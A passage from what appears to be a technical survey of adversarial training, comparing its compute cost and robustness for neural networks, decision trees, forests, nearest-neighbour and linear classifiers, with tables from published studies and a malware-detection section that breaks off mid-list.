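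One-shot retraining has a different formula. If the defender attacks the training set once with A steps and then trains for E epochs on the doubled set, the total is A + 2E passes. Compared with E epochs of ordinary training, the two procedures cost

$$\text{continuous: } K+1 \qquad\qquad \text{one-shot: } 2+\frac{A}{E}$$

| Procedure, with 100 epochs | Passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 1 |
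| Continuous, 1 attack step | 200 | 2 |
| One-shot, 100 attack steps | 300 | 3 |
| Continuous, 7 attack steps | 800 | 8 |
| Continuous, 10 attack steps | 1,100 | 11 |

The one-shot figure doesn't include training the initial model, which adds another 100 passes if the defender doesn't already have one. Even without those passes, one-shot retraining with a thorough gradient attack takes more compute than continuous training with a single-step attack.

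Measured training times roughly agree with the formula, which predicts 3 times the ordinary training time for two attack steps and 8 times for seven. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven attack steps took 5,418 minutes, 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, the ratios were 2.5 for two steps and 6.4 for seven.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much each extra attack step in training improves robustness on CIFAR-10. They tested every network with 20 steps of PGD.

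| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 |
| 3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 |
| 5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 |
| 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 |

Each extra step adds about 177 minutes. The first two extra steps raise robust accuracy by 19 points, but the last five raise it by only 3.5.

The formula assumes that both runs have the same number of epochs, but adversarial training may need more epochs than ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues' ordinary training run took 55 minutes, and their ten-step adversarial run took 37 times as long, rather than the 11 times given by the formula. The weight updates in the adversarial run took 214 minutes, which suggests it ran for about four times as many epochs as the ordinary run.

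### When one example takes 45 seconds

The comparison is very different when the attack is slow. AIMED takes 45 seconds per program, so attacking each of the roughly 6,150 malicious training files in the malware study once would take 77 hours, or 3.2 days. If a defender trained a neural network for 100 epochs and attacked all of these files in every epoch, the attacks alone would take 320 days.

With such an attack, the training time itself hardly matters, so continuous training takes about E times as long as attacking the same files once, where E is the number of epochs. The ratio here is therefore about 100 to 1 instead of 8 to 3. Repeated retraining falls in between, taking 16 days for five rounds over all the files. Attacks on different files are independent, so more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't change the total computation.

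This is the main practical argument for generating examples once. It is much weaker for image classifiers, because the defender can attack them with gradients and use several versions of continuous training that need less compute.

### Getting the attack gradient for free

A backward pass computes a network's gradients from its output towards its input. Ordinary training uses only the gradients for the weights, but the same pass can also produce the gradient for the input with little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use the weight gradients to update the weights and the input gradient to update the perturbation.

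The method takes only one attack step per weight update, which would make a weak attack. It therefore trains on each batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total compute the same. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. The perturbation is always slightly out of date because its gradient was computed using the weights from just before the latest update.

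| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, the free method matches the robustness of seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Raising m to 10 lowers clean accuracy further and adds no robustness. Shafahi and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on four graphics processors in about two days, whereas earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

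### One step from a random start

FGSM needs only one attack step, but networks trained on it had repeatedly failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small change could prevent this. Their method starts the step from a random point inside the perturbation budget and clips the result. An epoch of this training takes about as much compute as two ordinary epochs.

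They also used methods from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, such as a learning rate that rises and falls and lower-precision arithmetic. The rows below are all for models trained with these methods and a budget of 8/255. The test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
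| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

According to the paper, the single-step method is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with earlier published results, such as the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues, but in this table PGD training is 4.6 points better and takes 5.6 times as long. Much of the claimed speed comes from the DAWNBench methods, which sped up every form of training. They are a large part of why PGD training took 69 minutes here, compared with the nearly 83 hours that Wong and colleagues list for Mądry's network, although the two networks also had different architectures.

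The last two rows show that the method is fragile. A step of 16/255 always moves the image to the edge of the budget, and robust accuracy drops to zero. Those two networks have higher clean accuracy than the working one, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would have picked a network with no robustness.

### How single-step training goes wrong

Training against a one-step attack can fail in several ways. One is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues also saw it on CIFAR-10, where their wide network trained on FGSM examples scored 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

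The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on least-likely-class examples failed for a different reason, since that attack doesn't use the true label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the cause was gradient masking, meaning that the network had made the one-step attack less effective at finding adversarial examples instead of learning to resist them.

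They tested this by comparing the one-step attack with an iterative one. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, an undefended network, compared with 39.2% for examples made on the ordinarily trained version.

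An attacker could get around the misleading gradient by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. This raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a gradient step did.

The change can happen suddenly in the middle of training. In what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under PGD collapses to zero while its performance on single-step examples remains good. A random start doesn't always prevent this. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the collapse returns at larger budgets. It argues that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, not by making the examples more varied. For an image with d pixel values, FGSM always makes a change of length √d·ε.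 With a random start, the upper bound on the average length falls to between 58% and 100% of that. The straight-line approximation behind the attack is more accurate over a shorter distance.

The collapse also returns with longer training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A short training run can therefore finish before the collapse begins.

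Later methods have reduced the problem, but single-step training still falls slightly short of PGD. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several of these methods on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. At the smallest budget, N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy, close to the 23.78% of ten-step PGD training. At the largest budget, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while the paper's own method reached 3.46% and PGD reached 4.13%. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast method and still includes plain FGSM training in its comparisons to show which methods avoid the collapse.

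A defender who uses single-step training should run a short PGD attack on a few hundred held-out images after every epoch. This takes little compute and shows the collapse immediately, so the defender can go back to the last good weights. With this kind of early stopping, Wong and colleagues' version without a random start reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

### Borrowing examples from other networks

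The misleading gradients arise because the network being trained also determines how strong its own training examples are. Tramèr and colleagues break this link by taking some of the examples from other, fixed networks that they trained beforehand. In each batch, they replace half of the images with adversarial examples, which come either from the current network or from one of the fixed ones, chosen at random.

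The defender can compute all the gradients for the fixed networks before training starts, so the examples from those networks amount to a one-shot set. With two fixed networks, only a third of the batches need a new attack during training. The table gives error rates for Inception ResNet v2, a large ImageNet network, at a budget of 16/256. In the last column, the attacker makes examples on networks that were not used in training, and the figure is the error rate under the most damaging of 20 attacks.

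| Training | Clean error | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Single-step, own examples only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Single-step, own and borrowed examples | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Borrowed examples improve resistance to transferred attacks by 7.5 points but weaken resistance to direct ones. They add no protection against iterative attacks on the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

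The network finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition for defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% under attack. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network scored 97.9% on them without any attack. The attackers could not query the network.

The saving in computation is doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues didn't compute the gradients in advance, and their Inception v3 networks needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the earlier network of Kurakin and colleagues, partly because the batches were smaller. The extra epochs would have cancelled the saving. The method suits a defender whose attackers can't see or query the model, but a defender who expects a new attack on the model itself needs something stronger.

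### Carrying perturbations over between epochs

Zheng and colleagues also store a set of examples, but update it throughout training. Ordinary PGD training attacks each image from scratch in every epoch. Their method, ATTA, saves each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from there, so a single step per epoch gradually adds up to a strong attack.

Reusing adversarial examples from one epoch to the next works only if they stay harmful while the network changes. Zheng and colleagues compared a network with its own versions from one, two and three epochs earlier. All of these earlier versions scored above 0.93 on two measures of transfer, where 1 means that the examples do equal harm to both networks. Separately trained copies scored lower. On CIFAR-10, examples built up over ten epochs, with one attack step per epoch, raised the loss as much as 12 steps of PGD from scratch.

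Random crops and flips change the image's position between epochs, so the saved perturbation no longer lines up with it. ATTA reverses each crop or flip before it saves the perturbation, and without this correction robust accuracy falls from 50.96% to 42.55%. The network also changes so much early in training that old perturbations become useless, so ATTA clears them every ten epochs.

With one attack step, ATTA reached 50.96% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 134 minutes. Ten-step PGD training took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07%, though its clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher. Only part of this 15-fold speed-up comes from the saved perturbations. ATTA with ten steps does about the same work per batch as ten-step PGD, yet it took 690 minutes. This speed-up of about 2.9 times must come from something else, most likely ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs. The remaining factor of about 5 comes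 from taking one step instead of ten.

ATTA also suggests that adversarial examples remain useful for a few epochs while the model changes gradually, as long as the defender keeps updating them. But a complete retraining can move the model much further from the one the attacker first studied.

### Starting late

A defender can also train in the ordinary way first and attack only in the later epochs. If a share s of the epochs is ordinary, the cost relative to ordinary training falls from K + 1 to

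$$1+(1-s)K$$

If half the epochs use ordinary training and the rest use seven attack steps, the whole run takes about 4.5 times the compute of ordinary training instead of 8 times. The early epochs are the natural ones to run without attacks, because the network is changing quickly then and adversarial examples made for it soon become outdated.

Continuous adversarial training saves more computation if the defender already has a trained network. Ten further epochs with seven attack steps take 80 passes, about a quarter of the 300 in the one-shot example above, and every attack targets the current weights. A short run may leave the network relying on features that an attacker can easily change, so a defender should increase the number of adversarial epochs until robust accuracy on validation data stops rising.

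### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Training for more epochs can also make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. Deep networks overfit much less under standard training. For a CIFAR-10 network with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, using the weights from an earlier epoch cut the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

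Continuous adversarial training generates new examples in every epoch, so they don't become outdated, but the training images stay the same. The network can learn to resist attacks on those images without resisting attacks on others. As with repeated rounds of retraining, the remedy is to save the weights during training and keep those with the best robust accuracy on validation images.

This finding makes many published comparisons harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues matched the best methods of the time using plain PGD training with early stopping, so some of the apparent progress since Mądry and colleagues' work may have come from better stopping points. ATTA's higher robust accuracy may also be partly due to its shorter schedule.

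### Clean accuracy and the size of the network

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean inputs, and small networks lose more. Mądry and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network and a version ten times as wide. PGD training lowered the standard network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% and the wide one's from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the standard network's accuracy was 43.7% and the wide one's was 45.8%.

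A network can also be too small to learn anything from adversarial training. One MNIST network with only a few filters in each layer could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image after adversarial training. A defender may therefore need a larger network, which takes more compute to train even without attacks, and generating the attacks multiplies that compute.

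*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust ones still have substantially lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks in its sample range from 82% to 94% in clean accuracy and from 27% to 64% in robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first and a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues fifth. *Auto-ART* (2026), published two months earlier, lists the Wang network at 70.69% and calls it the state of the art. Because that network ranks fifth in the later paper, the record must be higher. Both networks are very large. Wang's has 70 layers and Bartoldson's has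 94, and each is 16 times the basic width.

The single-step network of Wong and colleagues scores 43.21% on the same leaderboard, about 27 points below Wang's. Even Wang's network misclassifies nearly three in ten of these small photographs when an attacker can change each pixel by at most an amount that a person would hardly notice.

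## Decision trees, forests, nearest neighbours and linear models

Continuous adversarial training updates a network's weights in small steps and attacks the network between steps. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers don't learn in small steps, so one-shot retraining is the obvious way to train them on adversarial examples. However, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, found that one round of retraining usually made nearest-neighbour classifiers easier to fool, helped single trees a little and left random forests almost unchanged.

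### Why one-shot retraining is easy to apply

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The learning algorithm builds the tree from the top down. It tries every feature and threshold on the whole training set, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats this on each part. New examples can change the first split, which forces the algorithm to rebuild everything below it. A random forest builds each of its trees this way. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the majority label among the k closest, so the defender retrains it by storing more examples.

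Boosted trees and linear models give a defender more choice about when to run attacks. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so the defender can run a new attack before each tree. The defender can train a linear model in one batch or in small gradient steps.

Trees also have no useful gradient, so the defender may need a slow search such as AIMED. The search usually takes much longer than refitting, which is another reason to run the attack only once.

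### A tree with one split

A small example shows when the method works. A harmless file has the value 2 on some feature, and a malicious file has the value 5. The tree has one split, at the midpoint, 3.5, and flags any file above it. The attacker can lower the malicious file's value by up to 2.5, from 5 to 2.5.

| Malicious values in the training set | Threshold | Attacker at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | Evades |
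| 5 and 3.49 (smallest evasion) | 2.745 | Evades |
| 5 and 2.5 (full budget) | 2.25 | Caught |
| 5, 3.49 and 2.74 (two rounds of smallest evasions) | 2.37 | Caught |

The smallest evasion only just crosses the old threshold. Adding it to the training data moves the threshold part of the way, so the attacker still has enough budget to cross the new one. Adding the full-budget example moves the threshold too far for the attacker to cross. So an attack that finds the smallest successful change is best for measuring robustness, but its output can be poor training data. This is consistent with the malware forest results, where only AIMED's large edits helped.

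The protection has a price, because the retrained tree also flags harmless files with values between 2.25 and 3.5.

With many features, even full-budget examples may not be enough to make a tree robust. Suppose the harmless file has the value 2 on each of 100 features and the malicious file has the value 5 on each. The first tree splits on feature 1, so the attack lowers feature 1 to 2.5 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. After retraining, a split on feature 1 at 2.25 separates the training data perfectly, but so does a split at 3.5 on any other feature. Only the split on feature 1 is robust, and an algorithm that breaks ties at random has a 1% chance of choosing it. In the worst case, where the algorithm picks a non-robust split whenever one remains, a defender who keeps every example needs 100 rounds.

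Here the defender could lower all 100 features at once. In real data, though, malware has higher values on some features and lower values on others, and the best direction to change a feature may depend on the values of the others. A deeper tree can also split several times on the same feature, so a moderate change may evade it when the largest allowed change doesn't.

### Finding the smallest evasion exactly

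*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) presents an exact attack on forests and boosted trees. The attack finds the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, with size measured by the number of changed features (L0), the sum of the changes (L1), their Euclidean length (L2) or the largest single change (L∞).

The attack turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables:

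- Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. If a feature is below 3 it is also below 5, so the program includes constraints that rule out contradictory answers.
- Each leaf gets a variable, and further constraints make exactly one leaf active in each tree, the one that the test results lead to.
- The sum of the active leaves' predictions must change sign, because that sum decides the label.
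- The program minimises the size of the change. Only crossing a threshold matters, so the cheapest way to change a test result is to move the feature just past the threshold.

The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by encoding a logic puzzle as a set of trees. Each condition becomes one tree, which outputs 1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it fails. The sum of the outputs is positive only if all the conditions hold, so a fast way to find an input with a positive sum would also solve the puzzle quickly.

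They therefore added an approximate attack for L0. It repeatedly changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the wrong label, until the label changes. To find each change, it follows every path the input could take through a tree if at most one feature were different. It visits each node at most once, which is much faster than testing each possible change separately.

Yang and colleagues describe an exact attack that also covers nearest neighbours. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers divide the input space into flat-sided regions, each with one label. The attack finds the closest point in every region with a different label and returns the closest of these. An exact search is practical for a single tree, which has one region per leaf, and for a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, which has one per stored example. A forest of T trees with L leaves each can have up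 to L^T regions, so the attack searches only those around 100 nearby training points with a different label.

Weaker attacks can make a model seem more robust than it is. On one of Yang and colleagues' data sets, an older attack on decision trees changed inputs by an average of 0.254 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the exact results show that 0.051 was enough.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their attacks on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They trained the models on 11,876 images and measured robustness on 100 test images that every ordinary model classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, among the lowest in the study, but were the easiest to fool by all four measures. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was the hardest to fool.

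They then trained a new set of boosted trees with adversarial boosting:

1. Take the trees built so far and attack all 11,876 training images. Each attack may change up to 28 of the 784 pixels by any amount, and it pushes the score as far as it can towards the wrong label.
2. Combine the original images with the altered ones, using the correct labels.
3. Fit the next tree to this doubled set.
4. Replace the altered images with new ones, and repeat until there are 1,000 trees.

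The training used more than 11 million adversarial examples but never more than 24,000 images at a time. It is a form of continuous adversarial training that adds new trees instead of updating weights.

The new model needed deeper trees, with up to six levels instead of four. It misclassified four of the 1,990 test images (0.20%), compared with five (0.25%) for the ordinary boosted trees, so the method did not visibly reduce accuracy on clean images.

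The hardened model was the most robust in the study under L0, the measure used in training. It was less robust than the ordinary boosted trees under the other three measures, so an attacker who changed many pixels slightly could fool it more easily.

The L0 improvement may be smaller than it looks. The solver could find the exact smallest change for the ordinary trees, but on the hardened model it had not finished after a day. Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasion it found within an hour, so smaller ones may exist. The losses under the other measures are more certain, because a better attack could only make the hardened model look worse.

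*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the early trees are the cause. Boosting never revises a tree, so the first few, built before the ensemble had been trained on many attacks, remain in the final model, whereas in a neural network every new example can change all the weights. Keeping these trees is a weakness of adversarial boosting, but it doesn't explain why the same early trees allowed a large gain under L0. A simpler explanation is that the training attacks always changed a few pixels by a lot, so the later trees learned to resist only that kind of attack.

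### Growing trees that resist attack

Changing how the algorithm chooses splits can also make a tree more robust. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a set of ten points. An ordinary algorithm chooses a horizontal split that classifies them with 80% accuracy, but all ten lie so close to the line that an attacker can push any of them across it and reduce the accuracy to zero. Chen and colleagues' robust splitting method chooses a vertical split, which has only 70% accuracy but keeps it under attack.

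For feature j and threshold η, robust splitting replaces the usual score S with the worst score an attacker could cause:

$$RS(j,\eta)=\min_{\text{allowed changes}} S(j,\eta)$$

Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides. With m such points, there are up to 2^m ways to divide them between the two sides, too many to check at every possible split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check four: no point moves, all go left, all go right, or all change sides. They treat the lowest of the four scores as the worst case.

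On the same task of distinguishing 2s from 6s, the average change per pixel needed to fool the boosted trees rose from 0.064 to 0.315 under the exact attack, a 4.9-fold increase. Accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 99.8% for ordinary trees. Adversarial boosting, by contrast, had made the trees less robust by this measure. A search that used only the model's outputs found average changes of 0.168 and 0.406, a 2.4-fold increase.

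Other data sets showed smaller gains in robustness and larger losses in accuracy. On cod-rna, an RNA data set, the smallest change needed to fool the model rose by 59%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, object that the four cases can miss the most harmful combination. Their algorithm, Treant, sorts the training points at each split into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those the attacker can send either way. Call these sets D_l, D_r and D_u, and let a and b be the predictions on the left and right. Treant chooses a and b to minimise

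$$\sum_{D_l}\ell(a,y)+\sum_{D_r}\ell(b,y)+\sum_{D_u}\max\{\ell(a,y),\ell(b,y)\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one point. For each point in D_u, the formula uses whichever prediction gives the higher loss, so it covers every combination of predictions without listing them. For common losses the function is convex, and standard software can minimise it.

A second problem is that a new split further down the tree can give the attacker a better option elsewhere in it. Calzavara and colleagues show this with seven training points. An ordinary split has a loss of 2, which rises to 5 under attack. Choosing the predictions with the formula lowers the loss under attack to 3.7. Adding another split then raises it to 3.75, because the attacker now does better by leaving one point unaltered and letting it go left. Treant therefore carries constraints down the tree that stop a new split from making a different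 attack more effective. With these constraints, the same split lowers the loss under attack to 3.

Treant also solves the example with 100 features in a single fit. It tries thresholds at the training values, and the rule "harmless if the value is at most 2" catches any malicious file whose value can't go below 2.5. The rule works on whichever feature the tree splits on, so Treant needs no adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues' version tries only midpoints between neighbouring values, and this example has one midpoint per feature, at 3.5. Real data usually have many more midpoints.

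### Treant against adversarial boosting

Calzavara and colleagues compared the three methods on data about income, wine quality and credit-card defaults. Their attackers follow rules about what they can change, and each change uses part of a budget. In the income data, for example, claiming one level less education uses 20 units, and claiming up to four more working hours a week uses 100. The budget was the same in training and testing. The table shows the area under the ROC curve under the strongest attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

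| Data set and budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Income, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine, 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit, 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Adversarial boosting does about as well as Treant with small budgets but much worse with large ones. Some of that difference may come from the type of ensemble, because Treant's trees form a random forest, and in the same study ordinary random forests usually resisted attack better than ordinary boosted trees.

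Robust splitting does worse than adversarial boosting in every row, the opposite of the result for handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues designed robust splitting for attackers who can move each feature up or down by the same amount, but the attackers here follow one-sided rules and share a budget between features. The two studies suggest that matching the training method to the attacker matters more than whether the defender adds examples or changes the splits.

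### Limiting how many trees an attacker can reach

*Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) addresses an attacker who can change only a few features, but by any amount. The method divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each group. An attacker who changes b features can affect at most b trees, so at least b + 1 trees, a majority, vote as before. With b = 2, at least three of the five trees keep their votes. The method repeats this with new random groups and combines all the trees, and a majority of them still keep their votes.

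This guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the new values. However, it only ensures that the three unaffected trees' votes stay the same, not that they are correct. If one of those trees was already wrong, the attacker can still cause a wrong majority vote. Using more groups also leaves fewer features for each tree, so the method needs data with many informative features.

The same paper offers a quick check for any forest. The tester assumes that a tree that classifies an input correctly will misclassify it if the attacker changes any feature on the input's path through the tree. If no choice of b features affects enough trees to change the majority, the input is safe. This assumption is pessimistic, so the check may miss some robust inputs, but it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy without running an attack. Defenders could also use it after one-shot retraining.

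Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, also trained models on different sets of features, with random noise added to the training data. A random selection of these models classifies each input. The aim is to increase the number of queries an attacker needs. The method works with any classifier, and the tests used synthetic data. Slowing an attacker's search doesn't necessarily remove the adversarial examples, and an attacker who already has a good surrogate may need few queries.

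### One-shot retraining on nine data sets

None of these comparisons tests one-shot retraining, since adversarial boosting makes new examples for every tree. Yang and colleagues do test it. They attacked each training point once, added the results that were within 0.3 of the original, and retrained. Then they attacked the new model and calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{average change needed to fool the defended model}}{\text{average change needed to fool the original model}}$$

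A score above 1 means the defence helped. The table gives the median over nine two-class data sets. Adversarial pruning, Yang and colleagues' own method, removes training points instead of adding them.

| Model | One-shot retraining | Robust splitting | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 0.83 | – | 2.59 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 0.88 | – | 1.75 |
| Decision tree | 1.11 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
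| Random forest | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.77 |

One-shot retraining lowered robustness on eight of the nine data sets for each of the nearest-neighbour models, but raised it on six of the nine for trees and for forests. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method usually leaves a classifier less robust than no defence, which is true of the results as a whole but not of trees and forests. The typical gain for forests is only 3%, though, and the attack on them was approximate, so it might have missed smaller changes to the input that would fool them.

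The table may understate how much one round of retraining can help trees. Yang and colleagues used an attack that looks for the smallest evasion, and retraining on such evasions worked badly in the one-split example. They don't report results for full-budget examples.

The score also doesn't measure clean accuracy. It averages over 100 test inputs that the model classifies correctly, so a defence can raise it by misclassifying difficult inputs, which are then excluded. If a model gave every input the same label, no perturbation could change its output and its score would be unlimited. Pruning in particular can benefit from this, because it deletes the training points closest to the other class.

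### Why added points hurt nearest neighbours

With k = 1, each stored example determines the label for the region of space closer to it than to any other example. Adding an adversarial example creates a new region and shrinks those of its neighbours. Neighbours from the other class then become easier to attack.

The harmless file at 2 and the malicious file at 5 show the effect. A nearest-neighbour classifier also places the boundary at 3.5, so each file is 1.5 away from it. Yang and colleagues attack both classes, which here produces a malicious example at 3.49 and a harmless one at 3.51. The stored points now alternate:

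| Stored value | 2 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Harmless | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious |

The boundaries are now at 2.745, 3.5 and 4.255, and each original file is 0.745 from the nearest one. Retraining has halved the change needed to fool the classifier. Full-budget examples would be even worse, because they would lie at 2.5 and 4.5 and leave each original file 0.25 from a boundary.

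The original boundary was already in the best place, halfway between the two classes, so the added points could only make it worse. A tree with a single split can't isolate each new point, which may partly explain why trees suffered less. With k = 3, the other two neighbours can outvote a single added point, so it does less damage but also gives less protection.

If only malware authors attacked, the defender would add only the malicious example, and the boundary would instead move away from the malicious file and towards the harmless one. One-shot retraining may therefore suit a nearest-neighbour malware detector better than the table suggests. But with many features, the added point still protects only the region around it, and the attacker can evade detection outside that region.

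### Removing points instead

Given a distance r, adversarial pruning removes the fewest training points needed to ensure that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart.

To find those points, Yang and colleagues draw a graph that links any two points that have different labels and are too close together. They then look for the smallest set of points whose removal breaks every link. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set efficiently. With three or more, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but an approximate answer still separates the classes.

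With k = 1, the separation guarantees that a remaining training point is still classified correctly if an attacker moves it by less than r. The moved point is less than r from its original position and more than r from every remaining point of the other class, so its nearest neighbour has the correct label. The guarantee doesn't cover new inputs, but those close to the remaining points get some of the same protection.

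For example, suppose malicious files are at 5, 5.5 and 6, and harmless ones are at 2 and 4.5. The harmless file at 4.5 puts the boundary at 4.75, so an attacker can get the malicious file at 5 past the classifier with a change of 0.25. With r = 1, the file at 4.5 is too close to all three malicious files. Removing it leaves no harmless file too close to a malicious one and moves the boundary to 3.5, so the attacker needs a change of 1.5. However, the classifier will now misclassify harmless files like the one removed.

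Pruning also has theoretical support. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, with enough data, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on the pruned set approach the best possible accuracy under attack at distance r. Kernel classifiers take a vote in which closer examples count for more.

Pruning needs no attack, and it fits batch training just as well as one-shot retraining does. The defender prunes the training data once and can then train any of these models on the result. However, pruning depends on a distance that reflects how similar two inputs are. L∞ does not do this for yes-or-no features, for instance, because any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart. Yang and colleagues suggest converting such features to continuous ones before pruning.

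### Linear models

When an attack on a linear model can change each feature only up to a limit, the stored adversarial examples are still as strong as a fresh attack after one round of retraining, provided that no weight changes sign or goes from zero to nonzero.

An L1 penalty makes the second case more likely. It lowers the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, and retraining can then give some of those features nonzero weights again. Kantchelian and colleagues also found that logistic regression was much easier to fool with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, which limits the squared weights, although both models had an error rate of 1.5%. They attribute the difference to the L1 model's large weights on a few pixels, where a small change has a large effect.

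One-shot retraining is often unnecessary for linear models. If the attacker is limited only in how much each feature can change, the defender can put the formula for the strongest attack into the training loss, as Balcan and colleagues did. When the attacker has to follow more complicated rules, as with spam or real programs, such a formula may not exist. The defender then has to run an attack, and repeated rounds with RAD are safer than a single round.

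## Neural networks for files, network traffic and text

A builder can use continuous adversarial training on any neural network, but realistic attacks on files, network traffic or text may be too slow to run throughout training. An altered program must still run and an altered sentence must keep its meaning, so these attacks have to search for changes and check them, while an attack on an image only has to follow the gradient. The builder can run a realistic attack once and retrain on its output, or train continuously with a faster attack. The faster attack is either a weakened version of the realistic one or one whose outputs aren't valid files, traffic or text.

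### Malware detectors that read raw bytes

MalConv is a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes, without features designed by experts. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, it catches 96% of malware. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained it to resist three attacks that change a program's bytes but not its behaviour:

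- IPR rewrites instructions in place. It can turn "add 24" into "subtract −24", for example, or swap the roles of two registers.
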